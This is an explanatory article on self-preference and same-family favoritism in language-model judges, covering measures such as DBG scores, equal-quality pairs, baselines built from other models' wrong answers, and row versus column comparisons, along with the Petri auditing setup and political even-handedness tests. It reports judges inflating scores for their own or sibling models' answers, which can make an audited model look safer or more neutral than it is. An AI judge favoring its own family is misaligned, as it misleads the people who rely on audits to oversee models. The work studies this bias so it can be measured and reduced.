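# Self-preference and same-family favoritism in language-model evaluators

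## Language models as judges, and what a favoritism audit asks of them

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by continuing a prompt. Developers and researchers also use them to grade text. A *judge*, which developers often call a "grader", is a language model that scores or ranks the answers of other models. Judges' scores now determine places in public rankings, serve as training signals for new models, and are used in audits that test whether a model behaves safely or treats political parties alike.

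The same developer often built both the judge and the model under test. One developer's models form a *family*, since they usually share data, methods or ancestry, and two models in the same family are *siblings*. If judges give inflated scores to themselves or their siblings, a good score partly reflects the tested model's relationship to the judge.

People use language models as judges despite the risk of favoritism because human raters are slow and expensive, and because the early results looked good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human experts on 80 two-turn questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81%.

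### How a judge delivers a verdict

The judge is usually an ordinary chat model given a prompt that contains the user's question, one or two answers to it, and instructions. Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to act as an impartial judge and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first write a short explanation and then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program can parse. The answers are labeled only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so the prompt doesn't state who wrote them.

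Most studies use one of three formats. In a *pairwise choice*, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This format brings out small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. In *absolute scoring*, the judge sees a single answer and scores it, say from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments, but a 7 from one judge may not mean the same as a 7 from another, and Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to drift whenever the judge model changes.

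In *rubric grading*, the judge decides whether an answer satisfies each item on a checklist instead of giving an overall verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used items ranging from mechanical rules, such as "no commas", to subjective criteria, such as the tone of a medical chatbot. Some items describe faults, so a "yes" lowers the answer's score. The judge doesn't compare the answer with a rival or rate it on a numerical scale, but it still has to make subjective decisions, such as whether the tone was right.

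A verdict can also be finer than the printed letter. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers who have access to those probabilities can use them directly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took the probabilities of the letters A and B at the point where the judge names its winner and computed

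score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, answer A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The printed verdict would have recorded only a win for A.

Pairwise verdicts are subject to *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its place in the prompt rather than its quality. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But the problem persisted after the models of 2023. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four families of freely downloadable models to compare answers by different models, and 55.4% of the pairs changed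 winner when the order changed. A judge that picked winners at random would contradict itself half the time, so a rate above half means that the order is influencing the verdicts.

The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, but researchers handle disagreements between the two verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also accept a win in one order and a tie in the other. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores. Awuni and colleagues point out that swapping can hide favoritism, because scoring a contradictory pair as a tie discards any real preference the judge had on that pair.

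### Auditor, target and judge

Grading answers to a fixed list of questions takes two models, the *target* (the model under test) and the judge. Many automated audits add an *auditor*, a language model that writes the test prompts and converses with the target.

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the documentation for the open-source auditing tool Petri, describes how the auditor, target and judge work together. A human first writes a short instruction that sketches a scenario. In the running example, the auditor has to play a user at the start of a manic episode and find out whether the target will support reckless plans. The auditor invents the user's circumstances, writes the target's background instructions and sends the opening message. Then it reads each reply and decides what to try next. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and take a different approach, and only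 the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. The target sees only the staged conversation. After the conversation ends, the judge reads the whole transcript and gives each behavior on a list a score from 1 to 10 with a written justification.

The user chooses which model plays each role. Petri's introductory tutorial, *First audit*, uses Claude Sonnet 4 as auditor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as target and Claude Opus 4 as judge, all from Anthropic. The example on the tool's current home page, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, also uses Claude models as auditor and judge, but its target is OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. These are teaching examples, not findings, but they show how easily the auditor, the target or both can come from the same family as the judge.

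A judge from the same family as the model being tested might grade a transcript too leniently, while an auditor from that family might never ask probing questions. Lenient grading is easier to check afterwards, because judges from other developers can regrade saved transcripts at modest cost but cannot grade conversations that the auditor never started.

### One matched probe, from prompt to score

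Audits of political or national bias mostly rely on *matched probes*, which are prompts that differ only in the person, party or state named, or in the political side taken. They aim to measure *even-handedness*, the degree to which a model treats both prompts in a pair equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduces one such test with a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy.

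Suppose one prompt asks for a persuasive essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and its twin asks for the same essay defending the Republicans'. The target answers each prompt separately. The test is whether the two essays show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, which can be judged without deciding which policy is better. A target that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other fails, even if every sentence in both essays is true.

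The judge then receives both essays and three options: (A) the first response is better, (B) the second is better, (C) the two are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description that accompanies the test, describes the scoring. The program compares the probability the judge assigns to option C with a threshold of 0.5 to decide whether the pair counts as even-handed. The target's final score is the percentage of pairs that count. If the judge assigns C a probability of 0.55 for the healthcare essays, the pair passes, just as it would at 0.99, but at 0.45 it fails. For pairs near the threshold, a judge that assigns C a slightly higher probability can turn a fail into a pass.

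This is an unusual pairwise choice because both answers come from the same target rather than from two competing models. A tie is ordinarily the uninformative result, but here it is the one the target's developer hopes for.

### When a high score is bias

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *Same-family favoritism* is its tendency to rate answers from other models in its family higher than judges from other families do.

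Wataoka and colleagues give a small example of what self-preference can look like. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it could not see the user's surroundings, then gave its list. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave only a list. The human rater and GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the plain list, while GPT-4 preferred its own answer with the disclaimer. One case like this proves little, since both answers were fine and the preference may reflect a judgment that disclaimers improve answers. Such a preference becomes interesting only when it recurs over many questions and always favors the judge's own text.

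A judge shows favoritism only if it prefers its own answers more often than their quality warrants. A judge that prefers its own answer in 90 of 100 comparisons may simply write better answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) considers the extreme case of a strong model paired with a much weaker one. If the strong model's answers are better every time, a perfectly fair judge will choose itself every time, and a careless study will mistake this for bias. Chen and colleagues therefore separate *legitimate* self-preference, where the judge's own answer is objectively better, from *harmful* self-preference, where it is objectively worse and the judge picks it anyway. They can tell these apart because they use mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check who was right, but the same check isn't possible for a persuasive essay on healthcare, which has no answer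 key.

Another innocent explanation is that the judge is lenient with every model. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 30% of the unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1 and the judge is equally lenient with both. If it passes only 20% of the unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference needs explaining. To measure family favoritism, they use the rate for other models in the judge's family as the numerator and exclude the judge's own answers.

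An audit of family favoritism must exclude judges' verdicts on their own text, because self-preference can look like favoritism toward a whole family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked answers from their own family more favorably than outside judges did. But the calculation included judges' rankings of their own answers, so it cannot show whether they also favor other models in their family. Awuni and colleagues avoid this problem by never letting a judge grade its own text.

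Without an answer key, the natural way to check a judge's score is to compare it with other judges' scores for the same answer. If a sibling judge gives the target 9 points and an outside judge gives it 8, the extra point could reflect favoritism or general generosity. Having both judges score a second, unrelated target helps distinguish the two. If the sibling judge gives it 7 and the outside judge gives it 6, generosity explains the whole gap. If both give it 6, the extra point is specific to the first pairing of judge and target. Making this comparison systematically requires a *crossed design*, in which every judge scores every target. With only two judges, the gap could still arise because the outside judge is too harsh on the first target. More judges or human ratings help determine which of the two is out of line.

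### From self-enhancement to sibling judges

The concern goes back to the 2023 paper that made language-model judges popular. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe the possibility that judges favor their own answers. They checked for it by comparing the win rates that judges and humans gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges that did also favored some other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed. They also noted that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

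Those figures describe models that are now many generations old, and the terminology has since changed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats "self-enhancement bias" and "self-preference" as two terms for the same tendency. Later work also narrowed the definition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reserves "self-preference" for cases where a model rates its own text higher although human annotators find the quality equal.

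Most of this research measures which model wins when models compete, whereas an audit of even-handedness compares answers from the same model. In the healthcare example, both essays come from the target, so a judge that favors its sibling has no rival to mark down. It could still help the target by choosing "similarly helpful" too readily, or by sharing the target's idea of what a balanced pair of essays looks like. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports "slight evidence" that some judges lean toward their own family in safety audits, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously but isn't direct evidence about politics. The open question is whether a target looks more neutral when a sibling judges it than when outsiders judge the same answers, and if so, by how much.

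## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

The simplest measure of self-preference is the average score a judge gives its own work minus the average it gives other models' work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports this raw gap for ten recent judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave its own work 5.78 on average and the others' work 4.92, a gap of 0.86 points. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave its own work 3.68 and the others' work 4.35, a gap of −0.67. These gaps may reflect differences in quality, because GPT-5.5 may have done better work than the other models and Grok 4.3 worse. When the researchers controlled for such differences, the apparent self-preference disappeared.

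A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because a judge that gives almost everything the same score can't show a preference even if it has one. Mistral Large 3 had a gap of only −0.08, but on every dimension it put at least 81% of its ratings on two adjacent scores.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write out what the raw figures mix together. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival answer, and let b be the judge's bias toward itself. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is then

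P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. Suppose a judge has no bias but its answer is better by one unit, so δ = 1 and b = 0. It picks itself with probability σ(1), or about 73%. Now suppose the two answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of one unit. It again picks itself 73% of the time. The win rate is the same in both cases, so separating them takes some independent knowledge of δ.

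### Questions with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues, a different group from Chen, Wang and colleagues, used answer keys to determine which answers to their mathematics, knowledge and programming questions were correct. They had eleven judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families each compare its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given different judges different opponents, and a judge will appear to favor its own answers more when its opponents are weak.

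Models that solved more problems chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 on knowledge questions and 0.77 in programming. But they were also better judges. When Chen, Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the problems and how often it picked the right answer ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was therefore justified.

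Qwen2.5-72B was the largest Qwen model in their test. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, 96.6% of its votes for its own answer were correct. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The first percentage is a share of its votes for itself, and the second is a share of the problems it got wrong. Suppose a judge answers 190 of 200 questions correctly and its rival answers only the other 10 correctly. If the judge picks its own answer on 185 of the 190 and on 8 of the 10, then 185 of its 193 votes for itself (96%) are correct, but it also chose its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

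The relevant percentage depends on the use. A strong judge makes few mistakes, so its unmerited votes have little effect on a ranking of models. But an audit is meant to find faults, so the cases that matter are those where the target did badly.

Even the 86% doesn't establish favoritism. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong has usually misunderstood something, and it may repeat the mistake when judging answers to that problem. It might have backed the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe the pattern as overconfidence, and their measure can't separate confidence in a mistaken idea from a preference for the model's own text.

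### Gold judgments and the DBG score

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. In its place, Chen, Wang and colleagues use *gold judgments*, the combined verdicts of three models that are not themselves under test: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They then compute

DBG score = (judge's win rate for its own answers) − (gold judges' win rate for the same answers).

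"DBG" is short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. It is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) in the notation above, so a judge with no bias scores zero however good its answers are.

One comparison tested Qwen2.5-72B against Llama-3.1-70B on general requests. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, so if anything, Qwen underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave the same answers would have suggested a slight self-preference.

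The DBG score removes most, but not all, of the effect of answer quality. A bias of one unit adds 23 percentage points to the win rate when the two answers are equally good, because σ(1) − σ(0) = 0.23. When the judge's own answer is three units better, the same bias adds only 3 points, since that answer would win 95% of the time without the bias. Two judges with the same bias can therefore get different scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the score as proportional to the bias only where the bias is small and largely unrelated to the quality gap.

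The measurement also depends on the gold judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human annotators on 100 requests that two Llama models had answered. The larger model's win rate was 63% according to the humans and 66% according to the gold judges, but humans and gold judges agreed on only 74% of individual requests. The win rates were close because the disagreements ran in both directions and mostly canceled out. They would not cancel out if the gold judges consistently favored one model's style.

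That kind of bias is possible even in this study, because Google made both Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the gold judges, and Gemma 2, one of the judges under test. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the gold win rate goes up and Gemma's DBG score goes down, which would hide Gemma's self-preference.

Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B and concluded that larger models make fairer judges. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the version with 14 billion had 2.1. But a judge could score as high as the smallest model without any preference for itself. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are better only 8% of the time, which is plausible for a tiny model against one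 140 times its size, its DBG score is 42 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers, uses a related measure called Answer Rank Bias. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. The effect persisted after adjustments for position in the prompt and general generosity, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. The method needs no answer key, and it can be extended to model families by having a sibling model judge the answer instead of its author.

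Strictly, Answer Rank Bias and the DBG score measure a model's disagreement with the panel. A model that favors medical answers listing every warning will write such answers and also rank them highly. If the panel prefers short answers, the model will appear biased, even though its judgment may be better than the panel's. Neither metric can show whether the model or the panel is right.

### Pairs of equal quality

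A researcher can compare only answers of nearly equal quality, instead of estimating the quality gap and subtracting it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests. Two outside models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

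One request was for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a plastic bag of white vinegar around it. Their scores, 9.25 and 9.375, were close enough for the pair to qualify. If a judge reliably chose its own version of the vinegar method, a large difference in quality could hardly explain the choice.

Yang and colleagues showed each judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted a vote for itself only if it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they showed the judge pairs of equally good answers from other models, designated one answer in each pair beforehand, and counted how often the judge chose that answer in both orders. Self-preference is the rate for the judge's own answers minus the rate for the designated answers.

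Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the designated outside answer in 43.4%, which gives a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the other end of the range, chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the designated outside answer in 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to zero. DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 0.024 and its V3.2 scored 0.226, so the developer of a set of models is a poor predictor of their self-preference.

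A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also score near zero. To catch this, Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 pairs of outside answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and checked how often it picked the better one. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of −0.001 but picked the better answer only 51% of the time. Thirteen models reached the required 80%, but only three of them were roughly neutral, while six clearly favored themselves and four clearly favored others.

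Subtracting the outside rate corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Under their definition, each answer in an outside pair takes a turn as the designated one. A judge that likes long answers will choose the designated answer when it is the longer one and reject it when it is the shorter one, so its preference cancels out. The outside rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favor itself after the subtraction.

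The quality scores are also coarser than the test requires, so some of the pairs labeled equal must be unequal. The scores that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defines a pair as equal. Averaging their scores helps, and the main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues made the margin stricter or looser. Three human experts agreed with the automatic labels 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

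Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five specific decisions. In four models with high self-preference, this method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, while the models' ability to spot clearly better answers stayed about the same.

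Most of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. If each model counts equally, the other three improved by only about 19% on average. Yang and colleagues did not test the remedy on judges that underrate their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear whether it reduces bias in general or only pushes every judge away from its own answers.

### Votes for other models' wrong answers

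The coin-tossing judge and the judge that repeats its own misunderstanding pose the same problem. Both vote for their own bad answers, and both might vote for anyone's. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Dani Roytburg and colleagues build a test around this possibility. They begin by splitting a judge's bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than the rival's. ILSP, for "illegitimate self-preference", is the average probability that the judge votes for itself when its answer is worse, and LSP is the same probability when its answer is better. The first product is *unearned credit*, the undeserved votes the judge gives itself, and the second is *unrecognized merit*, the votes it deserved but gave to the rival.

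Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, and it votes for itself on 90% of those 60 and on 40% of the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its bias is the difference, 0.10. A direct count gives the same result, since the judge voted for itself 70 times and deserved to win 60. A bias of zero can mislead because the two quantities can cancel out. For example, a judge that votes by coin toss and deserves to win half the time has 0.25 of each.

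To measure how much unearned credit a judge gives itself, Roytburg and colleagues take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace that answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, and ask the judge again. The *evaluator quality baseline* test measures the difference between the two probabilities. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 45% probability and for another model's wrong answer with 40% probability, only 5 percentage points are specific to its own text. When several other models failed the same question, the test uses the average probability across their answers.

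Google's Gemma-2-9B still shows a large preference for its own answers under this test. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it gave its own inferior answers 43.5% of the vote and other models' inferior answers 20.6%. Nearly half of its apparent self-preference therefore reflects how often it votes for weak answers from any model, and the remaining 22.9 points need another explanation.

The sign reverses for Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long reading passages. The model gave 33.5% of the vote to its own wrong answers and 41.1% to other models' wrong answers, a difference of −7.6 points. Without that comparison, the 33.5% would look like harmful self-preference.

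The test also overturned the best-known early result. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and GPT-4's preference for its own inferior summaries fell from 49.2% to −17.8 points on one dataset and from 47.2% to −22.8 on the other. These figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries. The reversal is also weaker evidence than one based on an answer key, because GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as the judge, labeled which summaries were inferior.

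The results for Qwen2.5 are directly relevant to the claim that larger models judge more fairly. The table covers general requests to which Llama-3.1-70B gave the better answer. The third column can be calculated from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answers | Vote for other models' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
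| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model, with a DBG score of 41.7, picks the worse answer about half the time, whichever model wrote it. The largest model in the table rejects nearly 90% of other models' worse answers but only 78% of its own. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they do make favor their own answers more. A larger model is still the better choice for accurate verdicts, but its size doesn't prevent favoritism.

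The differences in the last rows may reflect answer quality rather than favoritism. The test only ensures that both answers lost to the reference, and one may have been much worse than the other. A losing answer from Qwen2.5-32B could still be better than a losing answer from a weaker model, in which case the judge would be right to judge it more leniently. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For tasks with answer keys, they repeated the test using only models that had made the same mistake as the judge, and then using only the two models closest to it in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 under both rules. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from 4.4 to 13.5 under the first rule and fell to 2.1 under the second. The preference remained positive for both judges, but its size depends heavily on which models are used for comparison.

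If a judge also favors wrong answers from other models by its own developer, using those models for comparison will hide some of its preference for itself. Roytburg and colleagues reran the analysis without those models, and the results barely changed.

### How much of the preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues describe their summary figure, 89.6%, in conflicting ways. Their abstract can be read to mean that 89.6% of measured self-preference survives the test. But they attribute the same 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty in the introduction, and they state in the conclusion that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. The results support the introduction and the conclusion. Subtracting the vote for other models' bad answers lowers Gemma-2-9B's preference on AlpacaEval from 43.5 to 22.9, or by 47%. When the same calculation is done for each judge and task, the average fall over the 50 results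 outside the news summaries is 89.6%.

The figure is the average share of apparent self-preference that is explained away. An individual result can exceed 100% when a judge prefers other models' mistakes, as Llama-3.1-8B does on QuALITY (123%). Capping each result at 100% lowers the average only slightly, to about 85%. The average gives every judge and task equal weight, although results differ widely among them. About half of the tests still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answers.

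Self-preference fell by an average of 98.8% on mathematics and 89.3% on programming, but by 79.2% on general requests and 67.6% on a test of truthfulness, so a larger share remains on the tasks that most resemble ordinary conversation. The labels for which answer was worse on those tasks came from other models rather than an answer key, so some of the difference may come from labeling errors. But seven of eleven judges still showed a significant self-preference on the multiple-choice knowledge test, which has an answer key.

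Having judges reason step by step before the verdict is a popular remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. But reasoning should help judges reject wrong answers of every kind, so this drop need not mean less favoritism. Under the baseline test, the effect of reasoning was inconsistent. With reasoning, the difference rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 for Qwen2.5-7B on the knowledge questions.

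### Political answers, which have no answer key

None of these studies measured how judges assess political balance. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect self-preference to persist on subjective tasks, partly because its likely causes, such as a preference for familiar wording, lie in the model rather than the task. Their other reason is that many subjective answers contain verifiable parts, such as the factual claims and inferences in a persuasive essay.

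Their point about verifiable parts is sound but limited. In the pair of healthcare essays, a researcher could check the statistics each essay cites and see whether the judge overlooks errors by models in its own family. But this would leave out most of what the judge has to compare, such as the depth of the arguments and how willing the writer seems to make them. The argument from common causes is harder to assess after the work of Roytburg and colleagues, who found that most of the unmerited preference on tasks with answer keys came from judges' general difficulty with questions they had failed themselves. The equivalent for an essay is unclear, because a judge can miss a slanted tone without having failed at anything a program could check.

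Gold judgments can still be used, because a panel of outside judges can assess any text, but the panel's own *neutral point*, the position it treats as unbiased, then becomes the standard. If the panel and the judge share a political lean, subtracting the panel's judgments from the judge's removes that lean, and the judge appears fair. If their leans differ, the judge appears biased even when it is closer to the center. Human labels, which Roytburg and colleagues recommend for subjective tasks, would avoid relying on models, but people who support different parties may disagree about which essay got the better treatment. A human panel would need raters from both sides, and the researcher would have to report where they disagreed.

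Using equal-quality pairs has the same difficulty, since somebody must first decide which answers are equally good. The method also requires the judge to choose between its own answer and a rival's, but the even-handedness test compares two essays by the same target.

The comparison with other models' mistakes would be easier to adapt. Raters from both parties would pick out essay pairs that treat one side worse, from both the judge's sibling and an unrelated target, and match the two sets for how uneven the pairs are. The judge would then assign each pair a probability of being "similarly helpful". If it gave the sibling's uneven pairs 0.60 on average and the unrelated target's 0.55, most of its leniency would be general, and only 0.05 would be specific to the sibling. The raters would have to agree on which pairs are uneven, even if they disagreed about which party has the better healthcare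 policy.

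## Favoritism toward models from the same developer

Developers rarely have a model grade itself in an audit. The judge is more often a newer or larger model from the same family, so its scoring of answers from related models matters more than its scoring of its own.

Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families of freely downloadable models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. They collected one answer from each family to each of 194 prompts from three public collections of chat requests. A judge from each family then compared all six possible pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored text it had written. The researchers excluded a fifth family, Falcon, because its judge called 88.5% of comparisons a tie. They had set the rules for exclusion before calculating any favoritism.

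Each answer got 1 point if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order. A judge's *support* for a family is the average of these points over prompts and opponents. Judges' support averaged 0.551 for their siblings' answers and 0.483 for other families' answers. The gap, calculated before rounding, is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

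### The row comparison and the column comparison

The average hides a problem that appears as soon as someone asks which family is the most biased. The results fit in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family whose answers it judged. Awuni and colleagues break each cell of that table into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

Here μ is the average of all the cells, a_j is judge j's overall generosity, and b_c is the overall strength of family c's answers. The *interaction* γ_jc is the support that judge j gives family c beyond what the other terms predict. Favoritism toward siblings is γ_ff, the interaction when the judge and the answers both come from family f. Since b and γ are deviations from an average, the b terms sum to zero across the four families, and the γ terms sum to zero in every row and column.

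Each comparison splits one point between two answers, so a judge can't give every model a high score, and the four cells in its row always add up to 2. μ is therefore 0.5, and every a_j is zero.

The obvious way to measure a judge's favoritism is to stay in its row. Take the support it gives its own family and subtract the average support it gives the other three. Its cell for its own family is 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. Because the b and γ terms in the row add up to zero, the other three cells must average 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

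row comparison = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff).

The flaw in this formula is b_f, which makes a judge look more biased the stronger its family's answers are.

The remedy is to stay in one column, which means keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Take the support family f gets from its own judge and subtract the average support it gets from the other three judges. Now b_f appears in every cell and cancels out, leaving

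column comparison = (4/3)γ_ff.

Yi, which had the weakest answers in the panel, shows how much the choice between row and column comparisons matters. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the other families' answers an average of (2 − 0.497)/3 = 0.501, so the row comparison is −0.004 and shows almost no favoritism. The other three judges gave the same Yi answers only 0.421, so the column comparison shows a lift of 0.076. The average support for Yi across all four judges is 0.440, which puts b at −0.060 and γ at 0.057. The row comparison is close to zero because the judge's favoritism (γ) almost exactly offsets the weakness of Yi's answers (b).

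| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Column comparison | Row comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.057 |

Small mismatches in the table come from rounding. Qwen and Yi have the same lift, but the row comparison suggests that Qwen favors its own family the most and Yi doesn't favor its own at all. Across the four families, the row figures correlate at 0.95 with a standard rating of answer strength, so they mostly measure how good each family's answers are. The column figures correlate with that rating at −0.24. All four lifts are statistically significant, although Llama's is less than half the size of the others.

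The lift is also larger than a judge's bias in any single comparison. Suppose every judge adds 5 points to its own family's support whenever that family appears. Yi then gains 5 points from its own judge. Each of the other judges sees its own family in one of Yi's three pairings and lowers Yi's support by 5 points there, or by 1.7 points on average across the three. The column comparison adds the two effects, giving 6.7 points, the figure that Awuni and colleagues found. About a quarter of the measured lift could therefore come from other judges favoring their own families over the one being measured.

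### Ruling out quality

Answer quality can't directly produce a column lift, since all four judges read the same answers, but it could still distort the results in subtler ways. To check for this, Awuni and colleagues used a regression to predict a judge's support from whether the judge and the answer belong to the same family, then added controls for answer strength, style, length and several other features. The coefficient for a shared family rose slightly, from 0.270 to 0.301, whereas it would have shrunk if these features explained the lift. The higher coefficient multiplies the odds of a win by e^0.301, or about 1.35.

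Most of those controls came from the panel itself, so the researchers also had three human annotators with graduate training compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They discarded one annotator's labels as careless by standards set in advance. The other two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. On these 248 pairs, the family coefficient was 0.370 before controlling for the human verdicts and 0.382 after.

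The check would be stronger if the judges agreed more with the human labels. The panel matched the human consensus on 57.1% of the 266 pairs, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label. The human verdicts predicted the judges' votes, so they were somewhat useful as a control, but they are only a rough measure of quality because the two people who gave them agreed on two thirds of pairs.

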